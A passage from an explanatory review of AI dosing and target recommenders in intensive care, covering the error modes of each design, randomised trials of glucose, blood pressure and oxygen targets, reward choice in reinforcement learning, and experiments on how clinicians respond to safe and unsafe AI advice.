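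| Stale data | Removes the direct effect on the dose, but the target can still be out of date |
| Abrupt change | Passes control of the dose change to the nurse |
| Drug interaction | Passes to the doctor who chooses the drug |
| Pump or unit error | Removes errors in a recommended dose, but leaves errors at the pump |
| Unmeasured contraindication | Leaves it unchanged for the target and passes it to clinicians for the drug |

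Nurses can choose a wrong dose as easily as software can, but they can correct it by titrating the drug, which matters most when a patient responds unusually strongly or weakly.

Stale data are especially a problem with blood tests. OVISS carries the last result forward until a new one arrives, so an old lactate result can influence its advice for hours. The AI Clinician's training data listed some laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, before any clinician could have seen them. A target recommender may also use old results to choose a target, but the nurse adjusts the dose to the current pressure, which makes the arterial line especially important. MacKay and colleagues ignored episodes of low pressure shorter than five minutes because a detached probe or flushing the line can produce false readings. A nurse who trusted a falsely low reading would give too much drug, even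 if the target was good.

Some developers have tried to prevent abrupt dose changes while still recommending doses. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a version of their system that can change noradrenaline by at most 0.1 micrograms/kg/min at a time, so going from 0.30 to 0.05 would take three steps. Such a limit also slows the system down when a patient needs a rapid change.

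Limiting the step size does not make the rest of the advice stable either. With a maximum step of 0.1, the system recommended vasopressin 12.4 per cent of the time, and with 0.2 it did so 97.3 per cent of the time, although the two versions also differed slightly in a training setting. Zou and colleagues evaluated both versions only on patient records. A target can also jump, for example from 65 to 80 mmHg, but the nurse can still raise the dose gradually and stop if the patient gets worse.

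Clinicians who set the dose can respond to a drug interaction if it changes the measured quantity. If a doctor starts the sedative propofol, which lowers blood pressure, the nurse will see the fall and can give more noradrenaline. But the MAP won't show that a combination of drugs is making a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. Doctors and pharmacists have to check for that, whichever kind of system they use. The AI Clinician can't do it for them, because it treats all vasopressors as amounts of one drug.

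Pump errors remain because somebody still has to program the pump. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg and someone enters the weight in pounds, as 154. At a setting of 0.10 micrograms/kg/min, the pump delivers 0.22 micrograms/kg/min, more than twice the intended dose. The overdose will continue if a clinician enters a recommended dose and leaves it there. A nurse titrating to a target will turn the pump down after she sees the pressure rise too far, which largely corrects the error even if she doesn't know its cause.

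Units can also be wrong in the data a system receives. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions in their second database. A target recommender that uses the current noradrenaline dose also has to interpret such labels correctly. Units for glucose targets can be confused too, since 8 mmol/L equals 144 mg/dL, but an error that large should be obvious.

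An unmeasured contraindication can be a reason to avoid a drug or a blood pressure. Doctors who choose the drug can account for an allergy that is missing from the data. But the Edinburgh consultants also described conditions that change the target itself. They would keep pressure low in some patients with a tear in the wall of the aorta, to stop it from spreading, and one would aim for about 55 mmHg in patients with a leaking aortic valve. Some would also accept lower pressures in liver cirrhosis. If the software has no data on such a condition, it may recommend 75 to 80 mmHg. The nurse can reach that pressure with an ordinary dose, and will see no sign during titration that it is dangerous.

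### How closely staff keep to a target

The nurse in the worked example keeps the pressure within 2 mmHg of the target range, but real patients' pressures are often further from it. MacKay and colleagues recorded MAP every minute and counted periods of at least five minutes below the patient's target. The low pressure was mostly mild, but patients who received vasopressors had a median of 10 such periods and spent 5.1 per cent of the monitored time in them, compared with two periods and 1.0 per cent in other patients.

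Pressures above the target were probably more common. Among the patients who received vasopressors, MAP averaged 77.6 mmHg, although 34 of the 42 had started with a target of 65. The average includes some time after the drug had stopped, when a higher pressure doesn't indicate poor titration. But MacKay and colleagues also suggest that patients may have received more vasopressor than they needed. A nurse can easily read an order for "65" as a minimum, and then has little reason to lower the dose at 78.

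*Protocol adherence for continuously titrated interventions in randomized trials* reports a similar problem in a trial with explicit upper limits. It covers 117 patients on vasopressors who were randomly assigned to a target MAP of 75 to 80 or 60 to 65 mmHg.

| Hours on vasopressors | Target 75–80 | Target 60–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | 33% | 28% |
| Above range | 39% | 66% |
| Below range | 28% | 6% |

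Blood pressure was out of range for at least four hours in a row on about four in five days of vasopressor treatment. This happened without appropriate changes in the dose on only 8 per cent of days in the higher group and 13 per cent in the lower group, so staff were usually responding. A range of 5 mmHg may be too narrow to hold by hand in patients this ill.

STRIVE-MAP's bands are also 5 mmHg wide. If staff kept patients in the recommended band only a third of the time, much of the estimated benefit of choosing 70 to 75 over 75 to 80 could disappear. Titration is better at preventing large errors, such as the MAP of 92 in the worked example, than at maintaining small differences between targets. In this trial's lower group, staff erred mostly on the high side, which protects patients from low pressure but exposes them to more drug.

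### A dose range from the doctor

Clinicians can also set the limits within which software makes its recommendations. *Optimizing Real-Time Oxytocin Administration to Prevent Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Zhu, Qiu and Zhou, 2026) proposes a system for oxytocin, a drug that makes the womb contract and helps prevent heavy bleeding after birth. For a short period ahead, the doctor sets an acceptable dose range and a threshold that divides it in two. The algorithm recommends the lower or upper part as labour progresses, and the doctor picks the exact dose within it.

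For example, if the doctor allows 2 to 10 milliunits per minute with a threshold of 6, the algorithm can recommend a dose in the range below 6 or in the range from 6 up, but never 20. The doctor's range limits how wrong the dose can be. A system that recommends a blood pressure target does not limit the dose this way, because a nurse may need to give a great deal of noradrenaline to reach the target.

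But the range has to stay up to date. If a doctor applied this design to the woman with pneumonia and set a noradrenaline range of 0.20 to 0.40 for four hours, even the lowest permitted dose would be four times what she needed by the end. Zhu and colleagues let doctors choose the length of each period, but a patient who is changing quickly would need a short one, which would reduce the saving in bedside work they hope for.

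An analysis of American birth records estimates that a change in dosing would reduce average blood loss from 321 mL to between 115 and 150 mL. The method allows for some unrecorded differences between women but assumes that these did not influence the doctors' choice of dose. A reduction of more than half would be surprisingly large for a change in dosing alone, and no trial has yet tested it.

### The case for automatic dosing

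A closed-loop controller can check the pressure continuously, even when the nurse is called away to another patient. In the worked example, it could have kept lowering the noradrenaline between two and four o'clock while the nurse was busy. If the main difficulty is holding a known target, automatic titration may well be safer than leaving the dose to an overstretched nurse.

Closed-loop control of blood pressure is supported by better evidence than most dose recommenders. *A risk-aware individualized blood pressure target* cites randomised trials in which closed-loop control reduced the time with low pressure. Those results don't show that more patients survive, nor do they support automatic use of a policy like the AI Clinician's. A closed-loop controller can measure within minutes whether a change of dose has brought the pressure closer to its target, whereas the AI Clinician's doses depend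 on estimates of 90-day survival, which nobody can check during treatment.

Developers could connect a target recommender to a closed-loop controller, so that the recommended pressure went straight to the pump. This would probably keep patients in the recommended band for longer. But staff would no longer handle each dose change, so they could more easily miss a rising noradrenaline dose that should make them question the target.

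## Harm that a wrong target can still cause

Several large randomised trials have measured how much the target matters. Investigators gave two groups of patients different targets, and staff adjusted the insulin, vasopressors or oxygen to reach them. None of the trials tested machine learning, as investigators either fixed the targets in advance or, in one trial, took them from a simple measurement. The results still matter for target recommenders because a nurse aiming for 80 mmHg titrates the drug in the same way whether the number came from a trial protocol or from software.

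### Tight glucose control

In 2001, a trial of 1,548 surgical patients at a single centre found that using insulin to keep glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL reduced deaths. A second trial at the same centre, in 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no reduction in deaths. According to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, many professional organisations recommended tight glucose control, mainly because of these two trials, and hospitals adopted it quickly.

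The NICE-SUGAR trial then compared a tight blood glucose target with a moderate one in 6,104 patients. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* gives the ranges as 81 to 108 and 140 to 180 mg/dL. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome in critical illness* reports that 27.5 per cent of the tight-control group and 24.9 per cent of the moderate-control group had died by 90 days, a difference of 26 deaths per 1,000 patients. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). Two American specialist societies changed their recommended target in 2009, the year the trial was published.

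The most likely cause of the extra deaths under tight control is hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can injure the brain. An episode is severe if glucose falls below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L). *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* cites a study in which patients under tight control had five times the usual risk of severe episodes. It also describes a later analysis of NICE-SUGAR, in which 45 per cent of patients had moderate or severe hypoglycaemia, most of them in the tight-control group. Mortality was 23.5 per cent in patients without hypoglycaemia, 28.5 per cent in those with moderate episodes and 35.4 per cent in those with severe ones. But sepsis, liver failure and kidney injury also make low glucose more likely, and they kill patients in other ways. The randomised comparison is good evidence that the tight target increased deaths, although the evidence that hypoglycaemia caused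 them is weaker.

Severe hypoglycaemia was also common in a trial that compared tight glucose control using computerised decision support with conventional protocols. *Severe and multiple hypoglycemic episodes are associated with increased risk of death* reports that 253 of 2,601 patients across the two groups (10 per cent) had severe episodes, and 54 per cent of those patients died. These combined figures don't show whether the software made such episodes more or less frequent.

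One preprint found the lowest mortality at a glucose of 6.3 mmol/L (about 113 mg/dL), just above the tight range that increased deaths in the NICE-SUGAR trial. If a target recommender learned the same pattern from records, nurses could give every dose of insulin correctly and still bring patients close to that range.

### Blood pressure in shock

Three trials compared higher with lower mean arterial pressure targets. According to *Effects of mean arterial pressure target on mottling and arterial lactate normalization*, SEPSISPAM enrolled adults with septic shock in 29 French centres within six hours of starting a vasopressor, and staff kept to the assigned target for up to five days. The 65 trial tested a lower target than usual in British patients aged 65 or older with low blood pressure caused by widened blood vessels. OPTPRESS enrolled older patients with septic shock in 29 Japanese hospitals.

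The figures for the first two trials come from Critical Care Reviews. The OPTPRESS figures come from *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients with septic shock* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025). Where a cell has two figures, the figure for the higher target comes first.

| | SEPSISPAM | 65 trial | OPTPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 776 | 2,463 | 516 |
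| Targets (mmHg) | 80–85 / 65–70 | Usual care / 60–65 | 80–85 / 65–70 |
| Deaths by day 90 | 43.8% / 42.3% | 43.8% / 41.0% | 39.3% / 28.6% |
| Noradrenaline | 0.58 / 0.45 micrograms/kg/min on day 1 | 26.4 / 17.7 mg in total (all vasopressors, converted) | 15.6 / 9.6 mg in 72 hours |
| Time on vasopressors | 4.7 / 3.7 days | 38 / 33 hours | 65 / 42 hours |

In all three trials, patients with the higher target received more drug for longer. SEPSISPAM did not detect a difference in its main outcome, mortality after 28 days, which was 36.6 per cent with the higher target and 34.0 per cent with the lower one. These results are compatible with about four fewer to nine more deaths per 100 patients with the higher target, so the trial does not rule out considerable benefit or harm. It did detect one adverse effect, new atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), which developed in 6.7 per cent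 of patients with the higher target and 2.8 per cent of those with the lower one. Seven patients with the higher target and two with the lower one had heart attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the 65 trial, mortality was 2.85 percentage points lower with the 60 to 65 mmHg target, and the interval ran from 6.75 points lower to 1.05 points higher. The difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for patients' characteristics, and the investigators had chosen the unadjusted comparison as their main result. Serious adverse events were about equally common, at 6.2 per cent with the lower target and 5.8 per cent under usual care. Critical Care Reviews suggests that any benefit may have come from reducing the vasopressor dose when pressure was above the target range. Under usual care, patients on vasopressors had a median MAP of 72.6 mmHg, about 6 mmHg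 higher than in the lower-target group.

OPTPRESS is the only one of the three that found harm in its main comparison. The investigators planned to enrol 836 patients but stopped at 518, after an interim analysis showed almost no prospect of benefit and suggested harm. By day 90, the higher target had led to 10.7 more deaths per 100 patients (interval 2.6 to 18.9). Patients in that group also had fewer days without ventilation and fewer days without dialysis or similar kidney support. Arrhythmias, bleeding and events caused by poor blood flow were somewhat more common, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

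The true effect is probably smaller than 10.7 points, because trials that stop early tend to overestimate effects. The higher-target group was also slightly sicker at the start, and 16.3 per cent of its patients had no other listed illness, compared with 24.3 per cent in the other group. However, adjusting for differences at the start gave similar results. It is less certain how the higher target caused harm. The extra deaths were attributed to sepsis itself, rather than to blocked blood vessels or poor circulation. Endo and colleagues mention laboratory evidence that noradrenaline can suppress the immune system and help bacteria grow, but their trial did not test this explanation.

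Angriman, Momenzade and colleagues (2025), in *Blood Pressure Targets for Adults with Vasodilatory Shock*, pooled individual data on 3,352 patients from SEPSISPAM, the 65 trial and a smaller pilot trial. They estimated a risk ratio of 0.93 for death by day 90 with a lower target (95 per cent credible interval 0.76 to 1.07). According to NEJM Clinician, the absolute reduction was 2.6 percentage points. They put the probability that lower targets reduce deaths at 87 per cent, but rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

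TheNNT's *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* describes a later meta-analysis that included OPTPRESS, for a total of 3,873 patients in four trials. ReachMD's *Reevaluating Mean Arterial Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (2025) gives a risk ratio of 1.10 for death by day 28 with higher targets (interval 1.01 to 1.19). Higher targets therefore probably do some harm on average, though this conclusion depends partly on a trial that stopped early. STRIVE-MAP's bands require choices between closer targets, such as 65 to 70 and 70 to 75 mmHg, and the trials provide little evidence about these.

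### A target that raises the dose

An order for a blood pressure doesn't contain a dose, but together with the patient's response to the drug it determines one. Suppose the woman with pneumonia responds poorly to noradrenaline. Her MAP without the drug is 50 mmHg, and at a dose of d micrograms/kg/min it is

MAP = 50 + 39 × d / (d + 0.3).

In this invented formula, as in many drug responses, each further increase in dose has less effect. Her doctor accepts a recommended target of 80 mmHg, and the nurse raises the dose by 0.10 every 15 minutes.

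| Time | Dose (micrograms/kg/min) | MAP (mmHg) | Rise since last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0.20 | 65.6 | – |
| 12:15 | 0.30 | 69.5 | 3.9 |
| 12:30 | 0.40 | 72.3 | 2.8 |
| 12:45 | 0.50 | 74.4 | 2.1 |
| 13:00 | 0.60 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| 13:15 | 0.70 | 77.3 | 1.3 |
| 13:30 | 0.80 | 78.4 | 1.1 |
| 13:45 | 0.90 | 79.3 | 0.9 |
| 14:00 | 1.00 | 80.0 | 0.7 |

At every check, the pressure is below the target and the last increase has brought it closer, so another small increase looks correct. After two hours, the patient is on five times the dose that kept her above 65 mmHg. Raising her MAP to 85 mmHg would take a dose of 2.6, and no dose would raise it to 90. In a patient three times as sensitive to the drug, with 0.1 in place of 0.3 in the formula, reaching 80 mmHg would take a dose of only 0.33. The same target can therefore require very different doses, and a target recommender that doesn't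 predict the patient's response can't account for the difference.

Doctors would usually add other drugs before the noradrenaline dose got this high. Under the OPTPRESS protocol, they added vasopressin once a patient needed 0.1 micrograms/kg/min of noradrenaline. If the pressure was still too low, they could add another vasopressor, more noradrenaline, a steroid, or dobutamine, which makes the heart pump harder. Treatment still escalates, but across several drugs. Patients with the higher target received a median of 34.0 units of vasopressin in the first 72 hours, nearly three times as much as the other group.

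Clinicians can decide that a target doesn't justify the dose needed to reach it. In SEPSISPAM, they limited the vasopressor dose and left the target unmet in 16.5 per cent of patients with the higher target and 10.3 per cent of those with the lower one. They also moved 14 of the 388 patients with the higher target back to 65 to 70 mmHg because of adverse effects. In OPTPRESS, only two patients had their target lowered for this reason. To stop the escalation in the worked example, someone has to ask whether the last few mmHg justify the extra drug. Comparing the pressure on the monitor with the ordered target won't prompt that question unless the order also includes a dose ceiling.

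Evidence that the extra drug itself causes harm is indirect. Yokoyama and colleagues later analysed OPTPRESS and found that patients who received more noradrenaline and vasopressin over 72 hours tended to die more often, but how quickly staff raised the noradrenaline made no apparent difference. Sicker patients need more of both drugs, so the severity of their illness could explain the additional deaths.

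### Oxygen and surgery

*Conservative oxygen therapy in mechanically ventilated critically ill adult patients* (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports the UK-ROX trial, which randomly assigned 16,500 ventilated patients in 97 British intensive care units to an SpO2 target of 90 per cent (range 88 to 92) or to usual care. The lower target reduced exposure to supplemental oxygen by 29 per cent. After 90 days, 35.4 per cent of the lower-target group and 34.9 per cent of the usual-care group had died. After adjustment, mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher in the lower-target group, with an interval from 0.7 points lower to 2.0 points higher. Time in hospital and days without organ support did not differ significantly either.

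This neutral result is much more informative than SEPSISPAM's because its interval is about a fifth as wide, which makes a large average benefit or harm unlikely. The range of 88 to 92 per cent is the lower of the two that the oxygen model in EXPRESS can recommend. If the model assigned this range to patients at random, average mortality would probably change little. The model could still cause harm if it systematically chose the lower range for patients who need more oxygen.

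IMPROVE-multi tested individual blood pressure targets during major abdominal surgery, not in intensive care, and excluded patients with sepsis. Investigators at 15 German university hospitals measured patients' blood pressure during a night before the operation. They randomly assigned 1,142 patients to either a MAP target based on their own night-time average or the routine target of at least 65 mmHg. The median night-time average in the individualised group was 84 mmHg, according to Critical Care Reviews, so most of these patients had a target well above the routine one.

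The main outcome combined kidney injury, heart muscle injury, cardiac arrest and death within seven days. It occurred in 33.5 per cent of patients with individual targets and 30.5 per cent of those with the routine target, a risk ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.93 to 1.30). By day 90, 2.8 per cent of patients in each group had died. The individualised group received more noradrenaline (median 1.53 mg, compared with 1.25 mg). Ten of its patients had heart attacks within 90 days, compared with three in the routine group, but these numbers are too small to establish harm. More patients in the individualised group had chronic high blood pressure at the start, which may have worsened that group's results.

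An earlier and smaller surgical trial, INPRESS, found organ dysfunction in 38.1 per cent of patients with individual targets and 51.7 per cent of those under standard care. Critical Care Reviews notes that the two groups also received different vasopressors, so the benefit may not have come from the targets. IMPROVE-multi shows that a physiologically sensible individual target can lead to patients receiving more drug without a detectable benefit, though it doesn't rule out better ways of choosing one.

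### A reward that leaves something out

IMPROVE-multi also shows how a learning system can be trained toward the wrong aim. The individual targets nearly eliminated low blood pressure. The median burden below 65 mmHg, which combines how far and for how long pressure fell, was 6 mmHg-minutes, compared with 48 under routine care. If a developer had trained a system to avoid low pressure, the individual targets would have earned a high reward, although patients did no better with them.

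Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, compared two rewards directly, using 47,144 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. Their system recommends hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative, so it is a dose recommender. The reward for hour t of a stay lasting T hours is

rₜ = −w₁ × (painₜ / maximum pain) / T − w₂ × death,

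where the second term applies only in the last hour, and death equals 1 if the patient died by 30 days after discharge and 0 otherwise. For one policy, Romero-Hernández and Camara set w₂ to zero, so that only pain counted. For the other, they made w₂ ten times as large as w₁.

They then measured how closely the doses that clinicians had given to other patients matched each policy. Closer matches to either policy were associated with less pain. But mortality was higher when doses more closely matched the pain-only policy (correlation 0.119) and lower when they more closely matched the combined policy (−0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol, and the combined policy recommended the reverse.

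This fits the idea that a system rewarded only for reducing pain will recommend more dangerous treatment to relieve it. However, nobody treated patients according to either policy, and Romero-Hernández and Camara stress that the results are associations. Doctors often give more opioids to patients who are already dying, so a policy that recommends high doses will match the treatment of patients who die, even if the opioids did not cause their deaths. The study is therefore better evidence that the choice of reward changes the recommended treatment than that one policy is safer than the other.

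The choice of outcome also matters for targets, even with data from randomised trials. In SEPSISPAM, among patients with chronic high blood pressure, 31.7 per cent needed dialysis or similar treatment with the higher target, compared with 42.2 per cent with the lower one. In the 65 trial, 38.2 per cent of such patients died with the lower target, compared with 44.3 per cent under usual care. A system trained on SEPSISPAM to avoid dialysis could recommend 80 to 85 mmHg for the woman with pneumonia, while one trained on the 65 trial to improve survival could recommend 60 to 65 mmHg. Her nurse would see only the recommended target in either case.

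### Patients hidden in the average

A trial can find no average difference even if a target helps some patients and harms others. *Vasopressor Therapy* suggests this happened in SEPSISPAM, because some patients in the higher-target group did not need such a high pressure and some in the lower-target group did. This is possible, but the average result would look the same if the target made no difference to anyone, so the argument needs separate evidence that identifiable patients benefit.

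Patients with chronic high blood pressure seemed the most likely to benefit from a higher target. Based on SEPSISPAM, *Optimizing mean arterial pressure in septic shock* suggested that 75 to 85 mmHg might be preferable for them, but cautioned that individual targets remained unproven. OPTPRESS was a good test of this because more than half of its patients had the condition, and those patients did not benefit from the higher target on any outcome. Angriman and colleagues also searched their pooled data in several ways for a group that might benefit from higher targets. They found none, but their data can't rule out a small group or one defined by a combination of characteristics. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* uses the 65 trial to explore how to search for such combinations with models of individual effects.

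The argument has more support for oxygen. Besides the differences that Buell and colleagues found in ICU-ROX, *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* describes a trial of 726 patients with COVID-19 and severely low oxygen, in which a lower oxygen target led to more days alive without life support. UK-ROX showed no such advantage in a mixed population. The effect may therefore depend on the illness, although the two trials also defined their targets differently.

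Even if some patients benefit, a recommender has to identify them accurately enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Suppose a higher MAP target prevents ten deaths per 100 patients in one half of the population and causes ten per 100 in the other half, so that a trial finds no average effect. A system that classified 80 per cent of the patients in each half correctly would prevent three deaths per 100 patients overall, compared with giving everyone the lower target, and any accuracy above 50 per cent would prevent some deaths.

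The requirement is much stricter if the higher target is harmful on average. Suppose a quarter of patients like those in OPTPRESS would gain ten points from it. To produce the trial's average of 10.7 extra deaths per 100, the other three quarters must lose about 17.6 points. If the system is correct for a share p of patients in each group, the change in deaths per 100 compared with the lower target for everyone is

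0.75 × 17.6 × (1 − p) − 0.25 × 10 × p.

This is zero when p is about 0.84. A system that was right 80 per cent of the time would cause about six extra deaths per 1,000 patients, even though a quarter of those patients stood to benefit from the higher target.

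## How advice changes what clinicians decide

The estimate of six extra deaths per 1,000 patients assumes that clinicians follow every recommendation. If they accepted the good recommendations and refused the bad ones, the system would do less harm and might even help patients. Developers who leave the final decision to clinicians are relying on them to do this.

The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Doctors may follow advice because it is right, so researchers can detect this bias only by showing them both good and bad advice and comparing the responses. Two groups, in London and Pittsburgh, have run experiments on AI advice with intensive care doctors. All the experiments were on sepsis and tested advice about doses or treatments, not targets.

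### How far a recommended dose moves a prescription

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Imperial College London with 86 intensive care doctors. The doctors viewed the data of real patients with sepsis on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Each worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice. In some cases they saw only the patient's data, while in others they also saw the doses that clinicians had given to similar patients or the AI Clinician's recommended doses, with or without a short explanation of the recommendation.

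The researchers compared prescriptions from different doctors who saw the same patient under different conditions. When doctors saw the AI Clinician's advice, their fluid doses differed from the unaided doses by an average of 90 mL per hour and their vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms/kg/min. Both differences were statistically significant. When doctors saw other clinicians' doses instead, the differences were 70 mL per hour and 0.04 micrograms/kg/min, and neither was significant. These figures count differences in either direction, so they partly reflect ordinary variation between doctors.

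Doctors' attitudes to AI and years of experience were poor predictors of how closely they followed the advice. Their prescriptions became more uniform when the recommended dose was below what unaided doctors chose, but more varied when it was above.

Nagendran and colleagues' experiment showed that doctors prescribe differently when they see a recommended dose. It could not show whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knows the best dose for each patient.

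### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would reject clearly dangerous advice. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians worked one at a time in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again.

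The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which advised an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to steeply increase vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 91) and 29 per cent of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who asked for a second opinion instead of stopping the advice. A senior colleague would probably have refused the unsafe advice, but the experiment didn't include one.

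Even 83 per cent is probably too high for everyday errors. Festor and colleagues deliberately chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated the figure. The physicians were also under no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients.

Refusing a recommendation didn't mean ignoring it. To measure influence, the researchers used the formula

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose),

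which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. A doctor who starts at 0.20 micrograms/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.28 has an influence score of 0.2. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors would normally give, so a similar score could mean a larger change. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. In some scenarios, most of the shift came from physicians who also asked for a second opinion, so some of them may have known they were on uncertain ground.

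### Whether explanations help

Clinicians often ask for explanations of AI advice. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a qualitative study of clinicians' views, seven participants thought explanations could relieve mental overload and prompt safety checks. In theory, a doctor who sees why a system recommends a dose can also tell when its reasoning is wrong.

The London experiments give little evidence that explaining the advice makes doctors follow it more closely. In the computer experiment, adding an explanation to the AI Clinician's advice did not move doses any further than the advice did alone. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient most resembled the typical patient in the same cluster, and several doctors said these features made no physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely.

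In the simulated unit, physicians wore glasses that tracked their gaze. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the data from the 19 of 38 physicians for whom the tracking worked, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The AI screen showed the recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, including the predicted change in mortality and the past cases that had most influenced the advice. Physicians' gaze settled on this screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Their gaze settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but 19 physicians were too few to confirm or rule out a difference. Physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more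 often after unsafe advice.

This was not a fair test of good explanations, because each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not help a physician tell an overdose from a sensible dose. But Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In another experiment, advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or bad, so an explanation may make bad advice more persuasive.

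### A model that did worse in complex cases

Real systems rarely make errors as obvious as those in the simulated unit. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied advice from a working model that was good on average but often poor in difficult cases.

Like STRIVE-MAP, the model compares a patient with similar past patients, but it recommends a treatment. It finds the 100 most similar cases in MIMIC-IV and groups them by the treatment they received over four hours. The 12 possible treatments combine four options for fluid (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a drug that removes fluid) with three for vasopressors (none, one, or several). The model recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate among the similar patients. With 100 cases and 12 treatments, some of those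 death rates must be based on very few patients.

The researchers estimated how the model's policy would have performed in 6,928 patients whose data they had not used to train it. They scored survival as 15 points and death as minus 15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. They then repeated the estimate for patients who met one of four definitions of a complex case.

| Patients | Number | Model's score minus clinicians' (95% interval) | Difference from all other patients (95% interval) |
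|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | – |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (−8.11 to −1.29) |
| Many kinds of abnormal results | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (−9.73 to −1.42) |
| Four or more plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (−8.56 to 0.82) |
| High organ-failure score | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (−4.26 to 3.19) |

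Overall, the model scored better than the clinicians who had treated these patients. Compared with them, it did significantly worse where plausible treatments differed widely and where patients had many kinds of abnormal results than it did elsewhere. In both groups it scored below the clinicians, though that shortfall could be due to chance. These scores are off-policy estimates from records and have the weaknesses of that method.

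To avoid the problem, a hospital would have to recognise cases in which the signs conflict, which are the ones where doctors most want help. Excluding the sickest patients from the system wouldn't work, because severe illness alone did not make the model perform worse.

### Three ways of giving the same advice

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested what doctors do with such advice. Between October and December 2025, 228 critical care physicians in the United States completed an online experiment with six complex cases drawn from real patients. One patient was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia, on a ventilator and noradrenaline, whose MAP had dropped from 63 to 57 mmHg while her heart rate fell to 48. For at least four of the cases, each physician chose among 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours.

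A panel of five experienced intensive care physicians had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the model's advice. The researchers called the top-rated treatments for each case optimal, with one to four per case.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. One group saw the single treatment with the lowest predicted mortality, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third was advised to avoid the one to three options with the highest predicted mortality. Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Earlier work, including a 2025 randomised trial with primary care physicians by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, had suggested that less prescriptive advice might reduce over-reliance because doctors still have to choose for themselves.

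| Advice | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed it | Adjusted odds ratio compared with no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22) |

None of the types of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. The interval for the single recommendation's odds ratio excludes 1, but the p-value is 0.077 after correction for the number of comparisons. However, physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, interval 1.39 to 3.12), the opposite of what the earlier work had suggested.

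Decisions made with the single recommendation were better than unaided decisions in one of several alternative analyses (odds ratio 2.26, interval 1.36 to 3.74). That analysis adjusted for the quality of the advice and counted a treatment as good enough if it was rated at least 6 or was among the best-rated. The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, did not show this advantage. The single recommendation may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

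Physicians who saw mostly poor recommendations chose much better treatments than the model had recommended (56.3 against 31.8 per cent), and apparently no worse than they would have chosen alone.

### Moving part of the way

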